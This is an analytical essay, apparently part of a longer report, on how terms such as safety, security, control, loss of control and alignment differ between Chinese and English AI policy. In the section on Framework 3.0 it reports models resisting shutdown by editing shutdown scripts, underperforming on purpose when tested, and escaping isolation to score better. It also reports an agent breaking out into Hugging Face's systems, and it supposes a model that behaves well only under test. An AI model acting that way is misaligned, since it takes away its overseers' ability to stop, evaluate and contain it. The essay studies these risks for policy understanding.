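At least one project has run under all three names of the American institute. Scale AI announced a testing partnership with the institute in February 2025 and published the first result in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject of the test, DualChem, which has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. It measures uplift, or how much a model helps people beyond what they already know. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models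 and found that they answered most of the questions even when they had recognised the possible misuse. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The reply that the technical work continued is therefore right about what the centre tests, but weaker on how much the centre can do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, describes a centre with no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and officials whom the administration had asked to report informally to the White House. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to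 the White House.

These are more serious reasons for concern than a missing word, and the names do not reliably reflect them. Congress began asking about the halt in publication in August 2026, more than a year after "safety" was dropped from the name and before "super intelligence" was added.

### What survives translation

The usual Chinese translation of "AI Safety Institute" is rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo (人工智能安全研究所, "AI anquan research institute"). A translator who also uses anquan for "security" will give Britain's renamed AI Security Institute the same name, so a news report about the change would show identical old and new names. The translator could distinguish them by adding the English names in brackets. The translator could also use anbao, the separate word for security that Xingyu Zhao proposes, but many readers would probably think the institute studies guards and patrols.

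A reader who sees only the Chinese name could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. That is close to what Kyle said about the work, but the reader would miss the narrower scope and find the English-language argument about a retreat from safety very hard to follow.

The American change of June 2025 is easier to see in Chinese. In Taiwan, TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a report on the resignation of CAISI's director after three months, calls the centre rengong zhihui biaozhun yu chuangxin zhongxin (人工智慧標準與創新中心, "AI standards and innovation centre"). The name no longer contains anquan, which covers both "safety" and "security", but the word would reappear in a translation of the centre's tasks, the first of which is to improve the "security" of AI systems. In Lutnick's English statement, "safety" appears only in the name of the old institute, so English readers can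 see that "security" has replaced it. In Chinese, the centre seems to have dropped anquan from its name while continuing to work on it.

The name CAISSI inherits the ambiguity of Trump's "super intelligence", so researchers reading it in either language may think the centre deals only with hypothetical machines. Americans don't agree on the term either. Giella found federal agencies using both "SI" and "AI", sometimes on the same web page, while California's governor ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

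The distinction between "safety" and "security" is also a problem in French, where *sécurité* can mean either. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) translates the name of France's Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) as the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security". Canada's institute is officially the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle in French and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in English. The French names give no sign of a split between the two countries, though someone comparing the English names might think that France had sided with Britain and Canada hadn't.

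Japan chose a name that preserves the distinction between safety and security. It wrote the English words "safety institute" in Japanese script, as AI sēfuti insutityūto (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート), so a switch to "security" would be obvious. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. Canada's institute and its US counterpart, both members of the same international network, shared the acronym CAISI for over a year.

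### The network and the summits

That network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described their purpose as "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade publication MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

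The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology, but it hardly addresses the removal of "safety". The American member had dropped the word six months earlier and may also have been more comfortable with a name without it, though the British announcement doesn't give this as a reason.

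All ten members stayed in the network after it was renamed, and in 2026 they finished their first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. The Canadian institute published advice on which details evaluators should withhold, such as test data on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. All of this work would have fit the old name. But "measurement" commits the members to less, because a government can measure what a model can do without promising to act on the result.

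The titles of the international AI summits have moved in the same direction. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The titles are fairly easy to translate, so the shift from preventing harm towards using the technology is as visible in Chinese as in English. They are a weaker guide to what governments did at the summits. South Korea had already left "safety" out of the title of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, yet that meeting produced the statement on AI safety science that led to the network. The Paris summit is stronger evidence of a retreat from safety, since the American safety institute took no part in it. But China launched its own counterpart to the safety institutes at the same summit.

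### The two names of China's counterpart

China wasn't a founding member of the network. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes the new Chinese body as a bid for "a seat at the table". Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name, Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络), literally means "China AI Development and Anquan Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

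At first, the order of "safety" and "development" varied in English. DigiChina was already using the safety-first abbreviation on 6 February 2025, but the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a Tsinghua University page from six days later, follows the Chinese order. By July 2026 the same institute had put safety first, in its *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The 2025 version may just have been a literal translation by someone who didn't know the official translation.

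The English order suits the body's foreign audience. Singer and colleagues found that its main function is to represent China in international discussions, and its members introduced it abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. The English order also fits the views of several of the body's leading experts, who have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. The Chinese order is closer to the government's priorities, since Singer and colleagues judge that Chinese leaders put economic growth ahead of AI safety. The theme of the Paris launch event, "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", fits "development" more closely than "safety".

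"Research network" describes the structure more accurately. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and government research centres, and as of June 2025 it didn't appear to be set up to test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes. A foreign official who took "China's version of an AI safety institute" literally might offer to compare test results and find that CnAISDA had none. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so the official would need to approach them directly.

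## Control, controllable AI and loss of control

Chinese has several related words for what English calls "control", the reverse of the problem with anquan, where one Chinese word covers two English ones. English speakers use "control" for export controls, a driver's control of a car and human control of machines. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the newest edition of the Chinese risk framework, uses guanzhi (管制, "restriction") for foreign export controls, zhangkong (掌控, "to hold in hand") for people's control over the speed and direction of the technology, and the general word kongzhi (控制, "control") in the phrase "under human control".

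Two other words matter more in AI policy. Kekong (可控, "can be controlled") is a standard term of praise for a technology. Shikong (失控, "to lose control") describes a car, a crowd or an AI system that has got out of hand. Official English texts mostly have "controllable" and "loss of control", which are accurate as far as they go. But neither word tells a reader who is supposed to be in control, or of what, and there are at least four possibilities:

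| Who is in control | Of what | How it appears in Chinese policy | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Companies and what their models produce | A "controllable" regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision | Products or content that regulators can't supervise |
| A country | Its own supply of chips and software | Zizhu kekong (自主可控, "self-determined and controllable") | A foreign government cuts off the supply |
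| An operator | One machine | "Operational controllability", including the ability to interrupt a system | A model ignores an instruction to shut down |
| Humanity | Advanced AI in general | AI "always under human control" | AI competes with people for power |

Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition, includes in its idea of controllable AI guardrails that keep "generated content" controllable, which means filtering a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The operator runs the filter, but in China the state decides much of what it has to catch. A foreign negotiator who hears that AI must be controllable will probably think of an off switch rather than content filtering.

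Zizhu kekong is the usual Chinese phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners, and officials use it for chips, operating systems and whole supply chains. The worry behind it appears in Framework 3.0, where TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to block the global AI supply chain. A literal translation can mislead badly because zizhu is also the word for "autonomous" in "autonomous weapons". "Autonomous and controllable AI" sounds like a machine that acts by itself but obeys orders. The phrase is actually about who makes the parts, and a model built entirely from Chinese parts could still fail to shut down when told to. "Self-reliant" is a clearer translation of zizhu, though it won't resolve American objections to the policy.

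### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese technology policy used the term kekong (可控, "controllable") before it addressed AI safety. The 2015 National Security Law calls for core network technology and critical infrastructure to be anquan kekong (安全可控), usually translated as "secure and controllable". Foreign technology companies complained that rules based on the phrase would favour Chinese suppliers, so many Americans first encountered it in a trade dispute. The 2017 national plan for AI uses a longer version, anquan, kekao, kekong (安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable, controllable"), to describe how AI should develop.

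In 2022 China submitted a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons to a United Nations meeting. The English text calls for weapons that are "secure, reliable, manageable", according to an excerpt in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the first glossary by the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue. The Chinese text very probably uses the same three-part formula. "Manageable" is a weak word for a weapon, since people use it to describe things like workloads. Another passage in the glossary, which seems to be the Chinese experts' own translation from the same working paper, calls for weapons to be "controllably used".

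Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 lists controllability alongside anquan, reliability and fairness, as quoted in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report") (2024). The official English version of Framework 2.0 uses "safe, reliable, and controllable". Xinhua's announcement of version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), returns to anquan kekong, the four-character phrase in the 2015 law, and makes it a guiding principle.

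The adjective "controllable" has hardly changed in over ten years, but it has described networks, an industry, weapons and finally the evolution of AI. Someone who learned the word during the trade disputes might misread Framework 3.0 as protectionist. The meaning is usually clear in a full sentence but often unclear in a slogan from a speech.

### What counts as losing control

The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings dialogue define their terms separately. The American definitions, none of which is official, are in a glossary that Brookings (2024) has extended twice. The Chinese definition of shikong comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and the other two Chinese entries below come from the earlier glossary.

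| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | "The ability to understand, regulate, and manage an AI system's decisionmaking process and output" | "Also known as 'human control'": people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system, and a human is finally responsible for it |
| Loss of control | Humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for instance because it is misaligned or can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself | A system doesn't operate according to "human-intended objectives", or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
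| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an action is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | A human confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and executing the strike |

The American definition of controllability first requires that people understand the system. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, so on a strict reading no leading model is controllable, even if its operator can switch it off quickly. The Chinese definition requires an off switch and a person who is accountable for the result. The Americans also require an off switch, but under a separate entry, "AI governability", which comes from the US Defense Department and covers the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. An American expert who asks whether a model is controllable may therefore be asking about its reasoning,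 while a Chinese colleague answers about the switch.

Li Qiang, a military lawyer at China University of Political Science and Law (not the premier of the same name), wrote the 2025 paper. Li reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of shikong for AI, and builds one from the ordinary meaning of the word. Under this definition, once people have defined what control of a system requires, anything short of that is shikong.

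The resulting definition has two parts joined by "or". The part about oversight and intervention is close to the American definition, but the part about intended objectives is much wider. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn isn't doing what its owner intended, so it is shikong even if the owner can stop it with one tap. By the American definition, the owner is still in control. This difference could matter for the new channel on AI incidents. A Chinese official might report an agent as shikong if it misbehaved until somebody stopped it, and an American who read "loss of control" might think nobody had stopped it.

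English speakers haven't settled on a definition either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the term only when an operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted results. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe concerns ranging from an AI system quickly copying itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual loss of human influence. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, proposes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Judging by its name, "deviation" seems close to the wide half of Li's definition.

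Li also treats control as a matter of degree. A diagram at the end of the paper shows a scale from loss of control to absolute control, with risk as the second dimension. This scale could be useful to negotiators, who might agree on more control for a missile than for a chatbot without agreeing on a single definition. The scale doesn't fit very well with Li's English text, in which anything below a "threshold" is a loss of control. The Chinese sentence has no word for a threshold and literally refers to "situations that do not reach that control".

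The most surprising use of shikong is in Framework 2.0, which lists as a risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". In this scenario, terrorists use a model to learn how to make a weapon. The model does what its user asks, but the knowledge is no longer under control. Sheehan and Singer discuss the passage as a case of misuse, as most English-speaking experts would. An American delegate who expected a session on "loss of control" to be about rogue AI might be puzzled to hear about terrorism.

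But both governments do worry about this. Bessent's concern about non-state actors is much the same problem under another name, and putting both names on the agenda would probably clear up the confusion.

The Chinese text of the passage warns of what could happen without effective guankong (管控, "management and control"). The English version that Li quotes mistakenly reverses the meaning with "Without insufficient management". Jiang's (2025) China Daily article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, has "If not effectively governed". The version Li quotes then uses "control" for the next guankong, so readers can't tell that the two sentences share a word.

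### Two tests from international law

Li looks to international law for a more precise standard of control. Courts have used two tests to decide whether a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports.

The International Court of Justice applied the "effective control" test in 1986, in a case about the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court held that financing, training and equipping the Contras didn't make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Li describes the test as requiring proof of "direct orders for the actions in question", which is somewhat stricter than the court's wording.

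"Overall control" comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in 1999 had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Belgrade. The judges held that a state has overall control of an organised armed group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to financing or equipping it. The state need not have ordered any particular crime. The International Court of Justice declined in 2007 to use this looser test for state responsibility, so it still competes with the stricter one.

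Tsinghua CISS suggests that both tests could work by analogy if "the AI system" took the place of the armed group. A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty. One of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). OpenAI had paid for the agent, put it to work and trained it, though not in the sense in which a state trains an armed group. If a company can stand in for the state, OpenAI comes close to meeting the test for overall control even though its agent had escaped.

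Effective control, by contrast, is too strict a test for AI agents. Agents are useful because they work out steps that nobody ordered. If the test requires a direct order for each action, almost nothing an agent does would meet it, even when its operator is watching and could stop it at once.

I think the analogy fails because a court wants to know whose act it was, so that it can decide who is responsible, while an engineer wants to know whether anyone can still stop the machine. An armed group also has commanders, who can understand an order, refuse it and stand trial, and an AI system has nobody like that.

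The legal tests could still help assign responsibility. If one country's AI agent damaged a hospital network in another, the second country would want to know whether the first could disown the agent. The two governments could agree that a state is responsible for the agents it runs, whether or not it ordered the attack. This would be useful even though it wouldn't stop an agent from escaping.

### From a future risk to a present one

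TC260 included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in the first version of its framework in September 2024. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing shikong a principle of governance.

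The scenario's heading in version 2.0 uses tuoli renlei kongzhi (脱离人类控制, "to break away from human control"), which the official English version translates as "loss of human control". The Chinese is more vivid because it describes the AI breaking away rather than people losing control.

A related phrase, shikong fengxian (失控风险, "loss-of-control risk"), has appeared in English in three forms. The official translation contains a commitment to prevent "uncontrolled risks" that could threaten human survival. Jiang uses "runaway risks", and Reuters uses "loss-of-control risks". The official translation is the least helpful of the three because an uncontrolled risk could be anything that nobody is managing, such as a gas leak.

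English can also make a measure sound stricter than the Chinese does. In Li's bilingual quotations from version 2.0, developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential loss of control, but the Chinese beside it means only "developers regularly conduct tests", and the framework isn't binding. Its other measures include "circuit breakers", "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a system that leaves the final decision to humans.

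Version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, treats part of the danger as already present. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend as models learn and improve themselves, and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 also describes models that refused to stop when a user told them to and edited or disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation to get a better score and gained access to real outside systems.

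An English-speaking safety researcher would classify most of this as loss of control. TC260 classifies it as xingwei pianli yuqi (行为偏离预期, "behaviour deviates from expectations"), a safety risk of models. It applies shikong to agents' behaviour in a general principle, and to a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line. A foreign analyst who searched the document for shikong would therefore find the passage about the robot but miss the one about models that wouldn't shut down.

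Something similar may be happening with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities. Thorbecke reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that many people in the West underestimate China's progress in this area, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, this difference in vocabulary has had a more serious effect than awkward wording in a communiqué would.

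The overlap includes the concern about advanced AI as well as the word. Brookings lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication as causes of a loss of control, and the Chinese frameworks include all three. This is some evidence against the view in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, although they could believe AI is governable and still plan for a loss of control.

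The two sides may still want control for different reasons. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The difference between human control and Party control hardly matters for a model that copies itself across the internet, because neither Party officials nor American engineers want that to happen. But an open model on a personal laptop is under its user's control and largely outside the state's, so an American who agreed to keep AI "under human control" would not expect to have agreed to restrict it.

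Xi put the phrase at the centre of Chinese diplomacy in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI that is "always under human control", in the English quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China would cooperate, so the selection favours that view. The speech also matters inside China, because two months later TC260 put Xi's list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response into Framework 3.0 in the same order.

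Other official statements describe something closer to an operator's control of one machine. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should also have the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. An engineer could test these things, which makes them easier to discuss across languages than humanity's relationship with its machines.

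### Human control over weapons

"Meaningful human control" is a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, but neither team could find an official definition of it. Tsinghua CISS notes that it "is not an official military term" and that scholars developed it. The Americans took their definition from a think-tank paper. The US Defense Department's rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

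The Chinese experts understand meaningful human control as a series of checkpoints, while the American definition focuses more on the quality of the decision. If an operator has five seconds to approve each target on a list and no way to check it, the system could pass the Chinese test because a human has confirmed every strike, but it would fail the American one because the operator doesn't know enough. If a well-trained crew switches on a ship's defences, which then shoot down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot, the system might pass the American test and fail the Chinese one.

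China's 2022 working paper uses another standard, describing "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what humans predict. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding an off switch removes it from the category. "Acceptable" weapons must stay under human control, with a human able to intervene at any time. A lethal weapon that nobody can recall, but that doesn't learn, would seem to fit neither category. "Human control" can therefore mean approving a strike in the Chinese experts' glossary, but being able to call one off in their government's position. Both meanings are reasonable, but negotiators would have to choose one for a treaty.

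The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 avoided much of this by being narrow. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI summarises this as an agreement that AI should not be "given control of nuclear weapons", which is slightly different because the presidents' wording covers only the decision. It doesn't mention an AI system that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on such a system. Still, both governments had a specific human decision in mind, and here they seem to have agreed on the meaning as well as the wording.

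The accounts of the meeting between Trump and Xi in November 2026 differ much more. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, the first part means that the machine makes the decision and a human is involved in some way. The second part is stricter but covers only "major" actions. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A general could meet that condition by giving the order to begin and leaving the rest to software.

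China's official readout, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, does not mention military decisions. It includes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI anquan risks and keep AI "always under human control", but only as part of his own remarks. The part on what both sides agreed mentions an action plan for "constructive strategic stability" but not AI. The readout uses rengong zhineng (人工智能, "artificial intelligence") for the technology in Xi's remarks and chaoji zhineng ("super intelligence") in Trump's.

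A bad translation can't explain this difference, because the readout has no sentence about military use. The presidents may have discussed the point without China wanting to publish it, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general statement into something more specific. Beijing probably accepts a broad principle more readily than a military commitment, while Washington seems to prefer the military commitment. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026), published on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, states the wider disagreement in its headline.

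*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The governments would need to settle two questions that are about as hard in English as in Chinese: whether a cyberattack counts as a major military action, and whether a human has to approve each target or only the operation.

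## What alignment means in Chinese and in English

Aligning a model means training it to behave as someone wants, but English speakers haven't settled on whose wishes count. Suppose an airline builds a chatbot to sell tickets. The airline wants it to mention only its own flights, a passenger wants the cheapest seat on any airline, and most people would say it shouldn't lie about prices. The chatbot could be aligned with its developer's intent, its user's wishes or society's values, but here it can't fully satisfy all of them.

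Researchers often don't specify which sense of alignment they mean. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, found that the phrase "value alignment" is often imprecise. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) applies it to society as a whole, with "human values, ethical principles and societal norms" as the standard. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), separates two of the senses. A model has "value alignment" if it applies human values in new situations without instructions, and "instruction alignment" if it understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. A model that gave bomb-making help to anyone who asked would do well on instruction alignment but badly on value alignment.

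### How duiqi entered Chinese

*Duiqi* (对齐, "to line up") is an ordinary word for aligning the edge of a paragraph in a word processor. Staff at Chinese technology companies also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, much as English-speaking managers use "align".

The AI sense of the Chinese term is translated from English. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language survey from Peking University, gives "AI Alignment" in brackets after the Chinese term. It defines alignment as making the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values, and lists four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. This definition is at least as broad as most English ones. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Chinese scientists were already working on the problem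 in 2021, when Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six co-authors discussed how to instil human values in advanced AI. They suggested evolutionary algorithms, but concluded that copying the human value system this way would be extremely difficult.

The usual Chinese translation of "value alignment" is *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐, "value lining-up"). Neither phrase specifies whose values are meant.

Chinese policy documents first used a different verb. A national expert committee's 2019 principles for AI governance state that AI should *fuhe* (符合, "conform to") human values and ethics. The official Chinese text of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative uses the same verb, followed by a list of the "common values of all humanity": peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. The official English version translates *fuhe* as "align", so an English reader who finds "align" in a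 translated Chinese policy text can't assume that the original uses the researchers' term.

By 2025 the regulator's risk framework included the researchers' idea. Jiang writes that Version 2.0's appendix of principles for trustworthy AI "mandates ultimate human control and value alignment", but "mandates" is too strong because the framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's initiative, so the values are probably the ones on his list, though China also has a domestic list.

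### Does "value alignment" mean official values?

In some Chinese research, *jiazhi duiqi* does amount to obedience to the Party, as a sceptical foreign reader might suspect. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a set of dilemmas for testing and steering models towards "Chinese Social Values", described as rooted in Chinese culture. The 12 values, from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendliness, are the Party's core socialist values, *shehuizhuyi hexin jiazhiguan* (社会主义核心价值观), but the English name leaves out "socialist". The topics for the dilemmas came from the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. The researchers say they treat the list as one culture's framework and not as a universal account of values.

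Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CVC*, offer weaker support. They wrote 400,000 moral dilemmas and compared 17 models. Their aim was alignment "representing Chinese characteristics", a phrase that could equally refer to a culture or a political programme.

Other Chinese authors use the same term for something quite different. In a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu argue that the target of *jiazhi duiqi* should be values that all humanity shares, which rank above those of the user and of any community. Their candidate is "natural justice", a rule from game theory that would be hard to connect to the core socialist values. Under this rule, a player cooperates first, then rewards or punishes the other player's conduct, and makes amends after cheating.

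In a Fudan University lecture on alignment techniques, Huang Xuanjing uses two examples to explain why models need aligning. In the first, a chatbot suggests creative methods of suicide. The second is a question that invites the chatbot to guess which ethnic minority bullied a Han Chinese pupil. The lecture also lists helpfulness to the user as a goal.

Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, define value alignment as keeping AI consistent with human values by technical means. They worry that influence could also run the other way, with AI reshaping people's values. Sun works partly for a student affairs department under the university's Party committee, so this is a definition from inside a Party body, and it still refers to "human" values. (The English version of Sun's affiliation leaves out the Party committee.)

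Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent's research institute, goes further in *value alignment is a pseudo concept* and rejects the idea, so even a company's in-house researchers don't share one definition. The English translator, who used AI to translate the piece, strongly agreed with two of Wang's arguments: that humanity isn't a single subject, and that alignment runs in more than one direction.

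These texts make more sense if one separates the method from the target. *Duiqi* is a method, training or steering a model towards a target that the author or the state supplies. Xu and colleagues' technique shows how little the two depend on each other. They record a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for the option that upholds a value and for the option that violates it. They average each set and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *v*. While the model is answering, they replace the activations *h* in selected layers with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push. The arithmetic is not specific to Chinese or socialist values, and swapping the two options would push the model towards selfishness just as well.

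*Duiqi*, the Chinese term for alignment, does not mean compliance with political rules, though sceptics who read it that way have a point about practice. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to meet the regulator's political content rules, whatever its researchers mean by *duiqi*. American developers also align their models to chosen values. Anthropic, for example, sets out the values it wants in a document it calls a constitution. The two countries differ mainly in who chooses the values and in what happens to a company that chooses different ones.

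### Three people check the same sentence

Suppose a company states that its model "is aligned with human values", and three people try to verify the claim using criteria from the documents above and from China's rules for chatbots.

| Who checks | Whose values | What they would look at |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese regulator | Those in Chinese law and standards | Whether the model refuses forbidden questions and gives acceptable answers to permitted ones |
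| A Chinese safety researcher | Human intentions and values in general | Whether the model is robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical |
| A Western safety researcher | The developer's or humanity's, depending on the definition | Whether the model behaves well in new situations without instructions, and shows few signs of deception or scheming |

The regulator starts from the 2023 measures on generative AI. Their first article lists "national security and social public interests" before the rights of citizens and organisations, in Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *China: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. This official would learn very little from the phrase "human values" in the company's sentence.

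Suppose one model passes every question in the regulator's bank but behaves well only when it notices it is being tested. The regulator might approve it, while both researchers would call it misaligned. A second model never deceives anyone and stops when told to, but discusses Taiwanese independence frankly. The researchers might be satisfied with it, but the regulator would reject it. In this example the two researchers, who work in different languages, agree with each other more than the Chinese researcher agrees with the Chinese regulator.

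The lowest layer of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's plan for trustworthy AI, called "approximate alignment", covers basic techniques such as fine-tuning. In a higher layer, a model keeps reflecting on its understanding of human values, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares to Anthropic's training method. The laboratory also helped to draft China's content rules, so one person can work on both alignment and content control.

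### Which values models express in which language

If a model's values change with the language of the conversation, the company's sentence could be true of the model in English and false in Chinese. Several recent studies measure whether values change in this way.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about moral intuitions, and the other asks whether 19 actions, such as divorce or euthanasia, are justifiable. The models answered each questionnaire 20 times in English and in Chinese, with each model told it was Chinese, told it was American or given no nationality. The study compared their answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first questionnaire and 5,000 for the second. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling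 a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

This result doesn't rule out that Chinese models follow official values, though it seems to contradict the idea. The questionnaire on actions leaves out security and political regimes, where those values would show, because Haslett and colleagues had no recorded answers from Chinese participants on those topics. A model could, for example, share American views on divorce and still share the Party's views on Taiwan.

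Xu and colleagues found a larger effect of language in some models. They wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese, had them translated into five other languages, and asked four models how strongly they would support the action that upholds an official value. These are the average scores in four of the languages, with higher numbers for more support:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
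| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Meta's model supports the core socialist values in Chinese almost as strongly as Alibaba's models do, probably because the dilemmas usually set those values against short-term or personal gain, and most models choose honesty or justice over gain. The test is weak evidence of how a model would choose between, for instance, free speech and social order. Mistral's low score in Chinese may reflect its mostly English training, though that doesn't explain why it does best in Russian.

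Newer and larger models can be much more consistent across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. Mistral's model answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh. It also refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%.

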